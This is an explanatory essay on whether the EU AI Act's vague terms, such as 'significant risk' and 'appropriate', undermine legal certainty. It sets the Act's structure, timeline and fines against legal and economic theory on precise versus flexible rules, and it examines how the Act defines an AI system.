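# Does the EU AI Act leave too much room for interpretation? Vague terms, legal certainty and the case for concrete wording

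## What the AI Act regulates and what legal certainty means

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages until 2028. It regulates uses of AI according to their risk, banning a few, placing heavy requirements on others and leaving most alone. Many of its duties depend on words of degree or judgement, such as "significant", "appropriate" and "acceptable". Critics argue that such words prevent companies and citizens from predicting what the law requires of them. Defenders answer that a more exact text would soon have gone out of date.

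A company that builds lifts might add an AI system that monitors the sound of the motor and warns technicians when a part is wearing out. The Act's heaviest requirements apply if the system counts as a "safety component" of the lift, but not if it merely makes maintenance cheaper. The 2024 text defined a safety component as a part that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure endangers people or property, but it left "safety function" undefined, so the company could not tell from the text whether its system qualified. The European Parliament and the Council, which legislate jointly for the EU, acknowledged the problem in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They wrote in recital 7 (one of the numbered reasons that precede the law's articles) that the old definition lacked the clarity a provider needed.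 They then added a sentence that makes the component's intended purpose the test of a safety function.

### The structure of the Act

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text. Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity, such as a bank using a credit-scoring tool it has bought.

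At the top of the scale stand the prohibited practices in Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime, where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
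- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- biometric categorisation that infers traits such as religion or sexual orientation
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions
- systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is under product safety law, when the system is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses that include recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, make human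 oversight possible and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. However, under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 50 sets lighter transparency duties for systems that interact with people or generate content. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image, audio, video and text generators must mark the output as artificial. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's briefing, lists Commission guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that help companies meet these duties.

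The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. All providers of these models must provide documentation and have a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Anything outside these classes, such as a spam filter, carries almost no duties under the Act beyond a general one to support staff's AI literacy.

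The fines vary with the class. Article 99 of the original text, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), caps fines for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Article 99* sets the cap at €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those of the high-risk and transparency duties, and at €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities wrong or misleading information. The European Commission's *Article 101* page contains a separate provision that lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%.

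Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized enterprises at the lower of the two figures in each pair. Article 101 gives no such relief to providers of general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus extended the Article 99 relief to "small mid-caps", companies just too large to count as medium-sized, except for prohibited practices. Because the fines are so large, companies care about single words. A firm with €2 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €140 million under the ban on manipulation, and whether it has broken that ban can depend on whether a harm was "significant".

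### When the rules apply

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the eight original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; governance; penalties, except fines on providers of those models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; fines on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for content generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
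| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the uses on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The European Union legislature postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements do not yet apply, while the bans and the duties for general-purpose models already carry fines.

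Some systems will stay exempt from the high-risk requirements for longer. Article 111 exempts a system that is on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later undergoes "significant changes" or it is meant for public authorities. Under Recital 39, one lawfully sold unit extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model. Whether a system is exempt therefore depends on the inexact term "significant changes" as well as the exact date in the table.

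### Four ways a text can leave its meaning open

Complaints about the Act's wording often conflate several defects, or supposed defects. In *Defining Legal Vagueness*, Anesa (2014) uses "indeterminacy" as the umbrella term for them and treats vagueness and ambiguity as separate kinds. The distinction matters in practice because the two have different remedies.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases in which competent readers cannot say whether it applies. The classic example is a heap of sand. One grain is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet heaps exist. Anesa quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who adds the condition that users attribute their indecision to the word's meaning rather than to a gap in their knowledge, so more facts about the case will not help them decide.

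"Significant risk of harm" in Article 6(3) fits this description, and it is vague on two scales, because Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose one tool for checking benefit claims errs very rarely but leaves a family without income when it does, while another often errs by a few euros. The definition gives no way to rank the two risks or to decide which of them is significant.

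Numerical thresholds reduce this problem but don't quite remove it. An EU directive on environmental assessment, one of Anesa's examples, covers installations with more than 3,000 places for production pigs of over 30 kg. Anesa asks when the pigs should be weighed and by whom, given that their weight changes from day to day. The question is fair, but the threshold is still less vague than a term like "significant", because an inspector can settle nearly every case by weighing and counting the pigs, and there is no comparable way to measure significance.

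A text is ambiguous, rather than vague, if it has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be clear. Article 5 bans certain uses of "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", where "purposefully" can modify both adjectives or only "manipulative". If it modifies both, only deliberate deception counts. If it modifies only "manipulative", deception need not be deliberate, so a chatbot that misleads users without anyone having planned it could fall under the ban if the article's other conditions are met. Changing a few words would resolve the ambiguity without setting a threshold, as would a single court ruling that chooses one reading.

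Open texture concerns cases that the drafters did not have in mind. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Electric scooters would have raised the same question decades after Hart wrote. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe where someone must decide whether the rule applies, and that lawmakers cannot foresee every case that will fall in the fringe.

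The Act's ban on real-time biometric identification by police applies in a "publicly accessible space", which Article 3 defines as a physical place open to an undetermined number of people, whatever the conditions for access. Streets and shopping centres clearly qualify. A shared office floor that admits anyone with a day pass is harder to classify, since it is both a workplace and a ticketed venue. The definition is quite careful and leaves fewer unclear cases, but it can't settle all of them because new kinds of place will keep appearing.

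Finally, the legislature sometimes leaves out detail on purpose and names who will supply it. Article 6(5) requires the Commission to issue guidelines "specifying the practical implementation of this Article", together with a list of examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The article also sets four conditions under which a system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk, for example that it performs only "a narrow procedural task". Paragraphs 6 and 7 let the Commission add to, modify or delete these conditions by delegated act, which is binding law that the Commission makes under powers from the legislature. Under the AI Act, a delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects in time.

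These categories overlap. For example, "significant risk of harm" is vague, and the same article delegates part of the task of clarifying it. But people who object to delegation are concerned with democratic control and waiting time more than with language, and those who object to open texture are asking for foresight that no drafter has. Concrete wording is easiest to defend as a remedy for ambiguity, which rarely benefits anyone. There are serious arguments both for and against using it to replace vague terms.

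### Legal certainty in EU law

The principle of legal certainty is EU law's own standard for judging unclear rules. The book chapter *Legal Certainty in the Framework of Other General Principles of EC Law* states that neither the Treaties nor EU legislation had defined it, and classes it as a general principle based on the Court of Justice's case law.

The Court of Justice of the European Communities gave a standard formulation of legal certainty in *Belgium v Commission* (*Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)*, 2005). Belgium had asked the Court to annul a Commission regulation on state aid for employment, partly because it found the regulation unclear. According to the headnote on the legal database Lexploria, legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise, so that individuals can "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are" and act accordingly.

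In ruling against Belgium, the Court immediately qualified that sentence, which on its own would condemn much of European legislation. Some uncertainty about a rule's meaning and scope can be inherent in the rule, and a judge must then ask whether the text is too ambiguous for its readers to resolve their doubts with sufficient certainty.

The Court went a step further in 2017. Rosneft, a Russian oil company, had challenged EU sanctions, and one issue was whether a state may punish breaches of a regulation whose terms are still unclear. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it may: the Court can clarify the terms gradually and afterwards, and this does not stop a Member State from laying down criminal penalties in the meantime. (Penalties do attract a stricter test of clarity, which matters most for the Act's bans.)

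It is settled that an EU law may use general terms and leave courts to clarify them, so a claim that the AI Act breaches legal certainty simply because it contains words such as "appropriate" would almost certainly fail. The narrower legal question is whether a particular provision is so unclear that its readers cannot resolve their doubts. A provision can pass the Court's test comfortably and still be needlessly hard to follow, which is a drafting problem. Most of the criticism of the Act is about drafting, even where critics present it as a matter of legal certainty.

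### Who settles what an open term means

The company itself is usually the first to interpret an open term. For example, a provider that believes its system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk documents its own assessment and registers the system, and an authority may later ask for the documentation. Several bodies can then interpret the term, but their interpretations differ greatly in legal force.

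- The Commission publishes guidelines on how it reads the Act. They bind neither companies nor courts, although Article 99 requires Member States to take them into account in their rules on penalties. The Commission's delegated acts, by contrast, are law.
- The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Nobody has to follow them. A provider who does so gains a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal carries the standard's reference: authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. As European Parliament Research points out, codes of practice bring no such benefit, though a model provider may rely on one to demonstrate compliance.
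- National authorities may issue guidance, which has no binding force. Their decisions in individual cases do bind the company concerned, which can challenge them in court.
- National courts decide disputes between the parties before them. They can ask the Court of Justice what a provision means, and a court of last instance must as a rule do so when the answer is in doubt.
- The Court of Justice gives the only authoritative interpretation, which every court and authority in the EU must follow.

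*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes enforcement as a hybrid model shared by Member States and the Commission, with support from a board, a scientific panel and an advisory forum. This arrangement has advantages and drawbacks for open terms. One drawback is that authorities in 27 countries may interpret "appropriate" differently until the Court rules. The European Union legislature named divergent interpretation as a risk when it amended the Act.

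A different danger arises where the Commission supervises directly, because a cautious provider will treat its formally non-binding guidelines as rules. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and over systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For these companies, the Commission writes the guidelines, investigates and sets the fines.

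The provider can still go to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase such a fine. That process is slow. A judgment on what a term means also normally applies from the day the provision took effect, so a 2031 ruling on "significant risk" would cover a provider who read the term differently in 2028.

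## The arguments for precise wording and for flexible wording

Advocates of precise wording think the legislature should have specified in advance what open terms mean, so that providers would not bear the risk of misreading them. Their opponents reply that nobody knew enough about AI to do so, and that a precise rule with the wrong content is worse than an imprecise one.

Lawyers were debating whether to word laws precisely or flexibly long before AI. A precise rule, such as a speed limit or a closed list, settles its content before people act. An open norm, such as a duty to drive with due care, states an aim or a degree and leaves the content to be settled later. Legal theorists usually call open norms "standards", which is confusing here because CEN and CENELEC's technical documents are also called standards.

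### The case for precise wording

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), imagined a well-meaning King Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. Some of Rex's laws are secret or retroactive, and others contradict each other, change too often to follow, or are too obscure for anyone to understand. Fuller argued that a system which fails completely on any one of these counts is not a legal system, since nobody can have a duty to obey a rule they had no means of knowing. Joseph Raz, in "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977), reached a similar list from the simpler premise that law must be capable of guiding the people who live under it. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) takes the same idea from Scandinavian theory, citing Alexander Peczenik, who counted predictability among the basic democratic values,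 and Vilhelm Aubert, who made securing people's expectations one of law's five main tasks.

On this argument, a duty in the AI Act can change how a company builds a system only if the company can work out beforehand what the duty requires. A developer cannot tell from the phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" whether 92% is enough. The developer therefore has to guess, and two developers who both want to comply may build systems with very different levels of accuracy.

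Neither philosopher thought that every legal term should be exact. Fuller defended terms such as "good faith" and "due care", which rely on a meaning people already share, and warned that false clarity can do more damage than honest vagueness. For Raz, the rule of law is a matter of degree and competes with other aims. By their arguments, therefore, whoever wants to leave a term open must justify doing so, and this is harder where the term has no shared meaning. Drivers and judges have a century of experience with careful driving, but nobody has comparable experience with an "acceptable" risk to fundamental rights from software.

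Equal treatment is another argument for precise wording. Suppose two companies sell nearly identical tools for filtering job applications, one in Portugal and one in Finland, and the two national authorities disagree about what risk is acceptable. One company keeps selling while the other has to withdraw its product. A numerical limit in the Act would prevent this. But equal treatment also means treating different cases differently, and a single accuracy figure for exam scoring and for sorting emergency calls would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

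Precise rules also tend to make legal advice cheaper, which matters most to small firms because a legal opinion costs about the same whatever the client's size. A €30,000 opinion equals 3% of annual turnover for a company with €1 million in sales, and 0.003% for one with €1 billion. But the saving depends on the rule being short as well as precise, because a small firm may find 400 pages of precise technical conditions harder to use than one vague sentence.

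A vague term also gives officials room to favour a national champion or go after an unpopular foreign company, and it will be hard to prove in court that they misread the law. Vagueness can make an honest official's work harder too. To fine a company for inadequate testing, the authority must first establish what adequate testing was, against a company with good lawyers and its own plausible reading of the law. If the law required testing on at least 5,000 cases, the authority would only need to count them. Critics who fear arbitrary enforcement and critics who fear no enforcement can therefore both argue for precise wording.

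### Too much compliance and too little

A common complaint about vague terms is that careful firms do more than the law requires, or drop useful products, for fear of a fine. It often appears alongside another complaint, that careless firms do less than they should because nobody can show that they broke the law. Both can be true, but under different conditions.

Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out those conditions in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the economics bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission. Their example is a railway whose engines throw sparks that can set fire to farmers' fields. The railway gains from a higher level of risk, x, because it can run more trains or spend less on spark arresters. The expected harm to the farmers is L(x). At the socially best level, x\*, a little more risk would benefit the railway exactly as much as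 it would harm the farmers.

If the law sets a known limit at x\* and makes violators pay for the harm, the railway complies exactly. The result changes once the railway cannot tell where a court will put the limit. Let F(x) be the probability that the limit turns out to be below x, so that the railway is liable. If a liable railway pays for all the harm, then taking slightly more risk than x\* changes its expected profit at the rate

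[1 − F(x\*)] · L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) · L(x\*)

where the prime marks a rate of change. The first term is the extra harm that the railway expects not to pay for, because the court may find it not liable. This is the familiar reason for doing too little. The second term is the increased chance of liability multiplied by the whole bill, and it pulls the other way: by taking a bit less risk, the railway improves its odds of paying nothing. If the first term is larger, the railway undercomplies. If the second is larger, it overcomplies.

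The degree of uncertainty matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the right amount for a provider to spend on testing a system is €200,000, that authorities inspect half of all providers, and that any provider found to have spent less than the required amount pays a fixed fine of €600,000. The provider cares only about its expected costs. In the second and third rows, it considers every amount in the range equally likely to be the required one.

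| Amount the provider thinks the authority may require | Expected fines saved by another €10,000 of testing, within the range | What the provider spends |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly €200,000 | Not applicable | €200,000 |
| Between €150,000 and €250,000 | €30,000 | €250,000 |
| Between nothing and €400,000 | €7,500 | Nothing |

All three ranges have the same midpoint, and the fine and the inspection rate never change. With moderate vagueness, each additional euro spent on testing greatly reduces the risk of a fine, so the provider spends up to the top of the range. With extreme vagueness, each euro reduces the risk too little to be worth spending, so the provider spends nothing. The drop to zero is an artefact of the simple numbers, but the direction agrees with the literature. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) summarises *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal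 Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) as showing that uncertainty gives people a reason to overcomply, but that high levels of it can weaken the incentive and lead to undercompliance.

Better wording does not solve the separate problem of weak enforcement. If authorities in the example inspected only one provider in ten, the expected fine would fall to €60,000, and a provider concerned only with money would spend nothing even under an exact rule.

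How firms respond to uncertainty also depends on how the penalty is calculated. Calfee and Craswell compared a violator who pays for all the harm with one who pays only for the harm above the legal limit. In the second case, a violator who barely exceeds the limit pays almost nothing, so a safety margin isn't worth its cost and uncertainty leads only to undercompliance. The AI Act falls somewhere between these cases. Its maximum fines are very high, but Article 99 requires authorities to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. If authorities are known to be lenient with slight breaches, careful firms will have less reason to overcomply.

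Firms that dislike risk overcomply more, as a mathematical appendix to the paper shows. Under the same vague sentence, a bank with a reputation to protect may therefore drop a useful credit-scoring tool while a start-up that expects no inspection releases a poor one. Rewording the sentence would help with both, but the legislature could also lower fines for small breaches or relax the requirement while leaving it vague. In most cases of the model, relaxing the requirement shifts conduct in the same direction by a smaller amount. Higher fines are less precise. Economists often recommend dividing the fine by the chance of being caught, so that a one-in-four chance means a fourfold fine. Calfee and Craswell found that this works under the pay-for-the-excess rule but overshoots when a violator pays for everything.

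Firms have their own reasons to want clarity, apart from what is good for society. Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that greater uncertainty makes a firm more likely both to miss a legal requirement and to exceed it by a wide margin. The firm gains nothing from the wide margin, so on balance it loses. According to their 2017 summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, this harm arises when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger violations are more likely to attract it. Enforcement of the AI Act will probably work this way, since authorities with few staff will start with the most glaring cases. Baker and Raskolnikov conclude that large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. A company that lobbies for clear wording is therefore not necessarily lobbying for weak wording, and a legislature might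 be able to get companies to accept stricter rules by making them clearer.

### The case for flexible wording

The best-known argument for open norms is that technology changes faster than legislation, which the academic literature calls the pacing problem. The standard example is the history of the AI Act. As Larsson and colleagues recount, the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the service had 100 million visitors two months later. The legislature then had to change the text substantially while it was still under negotiation. Larsson and colleagues also cite the Swedish Contracts Act of 1915 as a law that has aged well, since it still governs how people conclude contracts although business and technology have changed enormously.

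The ChatGPT episode is weaker evidence for open wording than it looks. The 2021 proposal already contained many open norms, but the legislature still had to add rules because the proposal had no category for models like the one behind ChatGPT. Vague terms help when a new system fits an existing category and the question is how much testing or oversight is enough, but they help less when the categories themselves are wrong.

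Precise rules can also be overinclusive, covering cases that do not cause the problem they were written for, or underinclusive, missing cases that do. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha and Yeung, 2025) reports the criticism that the Act's list of high-risk uses, though meant to provide legal certainty, is underinclusive because harmful systems outside it are bound to appear. Numerical thresholds have the same weakness. The Act's computing-power threshold for general-purpose models, for example, can miss a small but capable model.

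A misfit becomes more serious when people exploit it. The directive on pig farms applies to farms with more than 3,000 places, so a farmer can build 2,990 and avoid it. A developer facing an exact rule can similarly split one system into two, or describe it as something the rule doesn't list. An open norm is harder to evade because an authority can look at what the system does. But this advantage depends on the discretion that advocates of precision distrust.

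Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue that uncertainty about the law can be useful when the people subject to it differ. They consider a duty to take reasonable care, which courts set at the level that suits a person with average costs. If everyone knows the exact level, people with very different costs all choose it, because falling just short makes them liable for the whole accident and going further earns them nothing. Uncertainty removes this jump in liability, so people who find care cheap take more of it and people who find it expensive take less. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this the smoothing channel. In their second mechanism, the projection channel, people judge what is reasonable partly from their own situation, so someone who can take precautions cheaply will assume that the law requires more.

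Applied to the AI Act, the model implies that a company with ample medical data would take "sufficiently representative" data to mean very good data, while a small company would aim lower. That may be efficient if the aim is, as in the model, to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions, but it is much harder to defend if the aim is to protect fundamental rights. When a diagnostic tool misjudges a patient, the harm to the patient is the same even if better data would have been expensive for the developer. Critics of vagueness would describe the projection channel as self-serving interpretation, although the people in the model are reasoning correctly from what they know.

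Another argument for flexible wording is political. Parliament and the Council must agree on one text, and governments that would never agree on a number can often accept the word "appropriate". Researchers have tested whether vague texts win wider agreement. Even if they do, the Commission, a standards committee or a court must later resolve the remaining disagreement about content, so unelected people may make the hardest choices.

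John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argued in "Rules and Principles: A Theory of Legal Certainty" (2002) that principles (his word for open norms) give more certainty than precise rules where the regulated activity is complex, changing and worth a great deal of money. He accepted that rules give more certainty where the activity is simple and stable and little money is at stake. In complex fields, he argued, detailed rules multiply because lawmakers fill each gap with another rule. The rules begin to conflict, and well-advised companies combine them in ways that nobody foresaw, as happens with tax law, until the outcome depends on which rule an official picks.

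Braithwaite drew partly on research into nursing homes. American inspectors applied more than 500 specific federal requirements, while Australian inspectors applied 31 broad ones, such as a homelike environment, and the Australian ratings were more consistent. The American inspectors could not keep 500 requirements in mind, so each enforced a personal selection. However, the two countries' inspection systems differ in many other ways that may also explain the result, and an AI system may be harder to inspect than a nursing home, which an inspector can walk through and understand.

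Braithwaite thought that certainty would be greater still if binding principles stood behind non-binding rules, and if regulators and companies talked to each other enough to develop a shared sense of what the principles mean. The AI Act is close to this design. Its open norms are binding, while the harmonised standards and Commission guidelines that give them detail are voluntary. It still lacks the shared understanding, because authorities in 27 countries are new to the subject and the high-risk requirements don't yet apply, so there are no cases to discuss. The Act's defenders can cite his argument as a reason to expect certainty eventually, but it is little help to a provider designing a product now.

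### When a precise rule is worth its cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, turned part of this dispute into a comparison of costs. Precise rules usually cost more to write, because someone must gather the information and settle the content in advance. Open norms cost more to use, because each person must work out what they require before acting, and an authority or court must then do it again. The precise rule is cheaper when

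extra drafting cost < number of regulated acts × saving per act

In a hypothetical case, an exact rule on testing might cost €10 million more to draft than the phrase "appropriate testing" but save €5,000 in legal and expert advice for each AI system. The rule would then save money overall only if companies brought more than 2,000 systems to market. This is why precise rules suit frequent, similar acts such as driving or filing tax returns, while open norms suit rare or varied ones.

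In this calculation, the pacing problem is about how often rapid change forces a rewrite of the rule. If the rule needs a complete rewrite every two years at the same cost, it must cover 2,000 systems in each two-year period to break even, instead of 2,000 in total. If companies bring out 600 systems a year, the rule saves €30 million in advice over ten years. Writing it once costs €10 million and leaves a gain of €20 million, but writing it five times costs €50 million and leaves a loss of €20 million.

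The cost of each update matters as much as the number of updates. If each update cost €4 million instead of €10 million, the five versions would cost €26 million and the rule's benefits would still narrowly exceed its cost. A legislature can lower the cost of updates by putting exact figures in an annex that the Commission can amend by delegated act, which takes much less work than a new regulation. A law can therefore be both precise and flexible, although companies must then follow a rule that changes.

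The calculation leaves out the cost of requirements that don't suit a system. If an exact rule forced pointless tests worth €2,000 on the average system, the net saving per system would drop to €3,000 and the break-even point would rise to about 3,330 systems. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of preventing harm. Kaplow's second argument is that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A precise rule with good content may therefore prevent harm to the people the law protects, where an open norm would only punish it afterwards.

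Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is settled, two questions that the debate about the Act often confuses. A precise rule can be simple or very complicated. His comparison depends on whether the content exists before people act, whoever writes it. If a harmonised standard defines "appropriate" accuracy a year before the duty applies, a developer who follows it is in nearly the same position as one under a precise rule, even though the article remains vague. If the standard arrives after the developer has built the system, the developer has had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and on this view many complaints about the Act's wording are about this kind of delay.

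### Applying the arguments to the AI Act

A company cannot wait for the theoretical debate to end before it complies with the Act. *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law* (Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Act to examine what it calls closure in legal compliance. It starts from the premise that an organisation must interpret a law before it can design any mechanism for complying with it, so open texture leaves the organisation planning under uncertainty. The editorial is addressed to researchers and practitioners in information systems, which makes sense because an engineer who decides which data to collect also decides what "sufficiently representative" means for that product, whether or not anyone has asked a lawyer.

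Larsson and colleagues assess the law itself, using the draft that leaked in January 2024. They treat predictability as a continuum and find that the drafters gave it up for adaptability in voluntary codes of conduct, the Commission's power to amend or supplement the Act, and harmonised standards. They also cite a power, introduced late in the negotiations, that lets the Commission designate an individual general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if the model is below the numerical threshold.

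Much of their concern is that the law can change. The Commission can add uses to the Annex III list, so a developer whose product is outside it today cannot be sure that it will stay outside. Even with time to adjust, a developer who did not document how it collected and labelled its training data may find it difficult or impossible to reconstruct this once the product is on sale. The Article 111 exemption for older systems would not help a product launched after the high-risk requirements had begun to apply. The law may therefore be unpredictable even when a new entry on the list is perfectly clear. In Fuller's terms, this is a failure of constancy, which more exact wording would not fix.

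Larsson and colleagues also question whether the definition of high-risk AI can be delegated under the EU treaties, which allow the legislature to delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law. The definition may not count as non-essential, because it determines who bears the heaviest duties. Still, they think the Court is unlikely to annul the Act on this ground. They conclude that a law about such a fast-moving field has to be flexible, and that this flexibility somewhat reduces predictability and democratic control. They don't try to show how large these reductions are, which is the main point of disagreement between the two camps.

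Smuha and Yeung make a harsher criticism, that the main problem with the Act's open terms is that providers interpret them first. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable", and the provider is the first to judge whether it is. The people who would suffer if the system failed, such as applicants for a benefit, might judge very differently. For nearly all uses on the Annex III list, the provider then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and puts the system on the market without an independent check. Smuha and Yeung call this "meta-regulation", in which the law sets broad aims and obliges companies to run internal control systems that meet them.

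They acknowledge that the approach has a rationale, since companies know their own systems better than any official does and one set of instructions will not suit all of them. But they doubt that it works without outside scrutiny, and they cite evidence from product safety. A study by Larson and Jordan compared toys in the United States, where an independent body must verify safety, with toys in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. Recalls are an imperfect measure, since a vigilant authority also produces more of them, but vigilance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

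Independent bodies can fail as well. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and about 40,000 women in France received them. A respected German certifier had approved the company's quality management system, but the procedure PIP chose did not require anyone to inspect the implants. Smuha and Yeung see the same weakness in the AI Act, where checks focus on documents and internal procedures.

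Vague wording was not the cause in either case. The rule on medical-grade silicone was clear, and PIP broke it. The evidence thus supports independent inspection more directly than precise drafting. The two still reinforce each other, because an inspector can test silicone against a specification but has no comparable standard for checking a provider's view that a risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Smuha and Yeung doubt that anyone could write such a standard, since whether an interference with a right is justified depends on the right and the circumstances. If they are right, more exact wording can improve the Act's technical requirements but will not settle its hardest term, which leaves the question of whether a company, a public authority or a court should decide first.

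## The definition of an AI system

The Act's rules for AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition in Article 3(1), so a company has to decide whether its software qualifies before it considers any duties. The definition is also the Act's clearest experiment with concrete wording. In 2021 the Commission proposed a list of techniques, which the legislature later replaced with a general description.

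### What each element excludes

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. Six of these exclude few or no systems.

| Element of Article 3(1) | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | No software at all |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Only tools that a person controls at every step |
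| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Nothing in practice |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Software that only follows rules written by people and, arguably, simple statistics |
| outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Almost nothing, since "such as" leaves the list open |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Almost nothing |

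The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" causes little uncertainty, although it may look like the vaguest in the definition. It is hard to say how much autonomy a given system has, but this rarely matters because almost any amount is enough. Recital 12 explains the phrase as meaning only "some degree of independence" from human involvement. In the Commission's view, a program has such independence if a person types in the data and the program produces a result that nobody specified exactly. By that measure, even a pocket calculator has some autonomy.

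"Adaptiveness" means that a system keeps learning while in use, as a spam filter does when it adjusts to the messages its user deletes. Because the word "may" makes this ability optional, a filter that stopped learning before its release also qualifies. The phrase's only effect on the Act's scope is therefore to prevent a provider from arguing that a model with fixed settings cannot be AI.

That leaves "infers" to separate AI from other software. Recital 12 gives the word two meanings: producing outputs from inputs, and deriving models or algorithms from data. Any tax calculator produces outputs from inputs, so only the second meaning can exclude ordinary software. The Commission therefore takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to the building phase, when developers train or program the system. But in the article, the system infers from "the input it receives", which sounds more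 like a system in use. The legislature could have removed this ambiguity by naming the phase it meant.

The recital then names two techniques that allow inference, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which reason from knowledge people have encoded. It excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". A diagnostic program with 400 rules written by doctors seems to fit both descriptions. In its guidelines, the Commission counts early medical expert systems of this kind as AI because they draw conclusions from the encoded knowledge, but it later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

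### The list of techniques in the 2021 proposal

A Council working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), reproduces the Commission's original definition. Software was an AI system if its developers had used at least one technique listed in an annex and if it could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that people had set. The annex had three entries:

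- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The last entry made the list very broad. Calculating an average is a statistical approach, so a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales from last year's average could have counted as AI. *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a post on the blog Minimize Regret, noted that the list included everything and welcomed this. The list offered a good deal of certainty, mainly because it excluded so little.

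Member states feared that the Act's definition was broad enough to cover traditional software, according to the news site Euractiv, quoted in ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*. On 6 December 2022, the Council narrowed the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). It said it wanted to provide clear criteria for telling AI from simpler software, according to Futurium's *Council of EU*. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council's work on the definition but remained unhappy with the Act as a whole.

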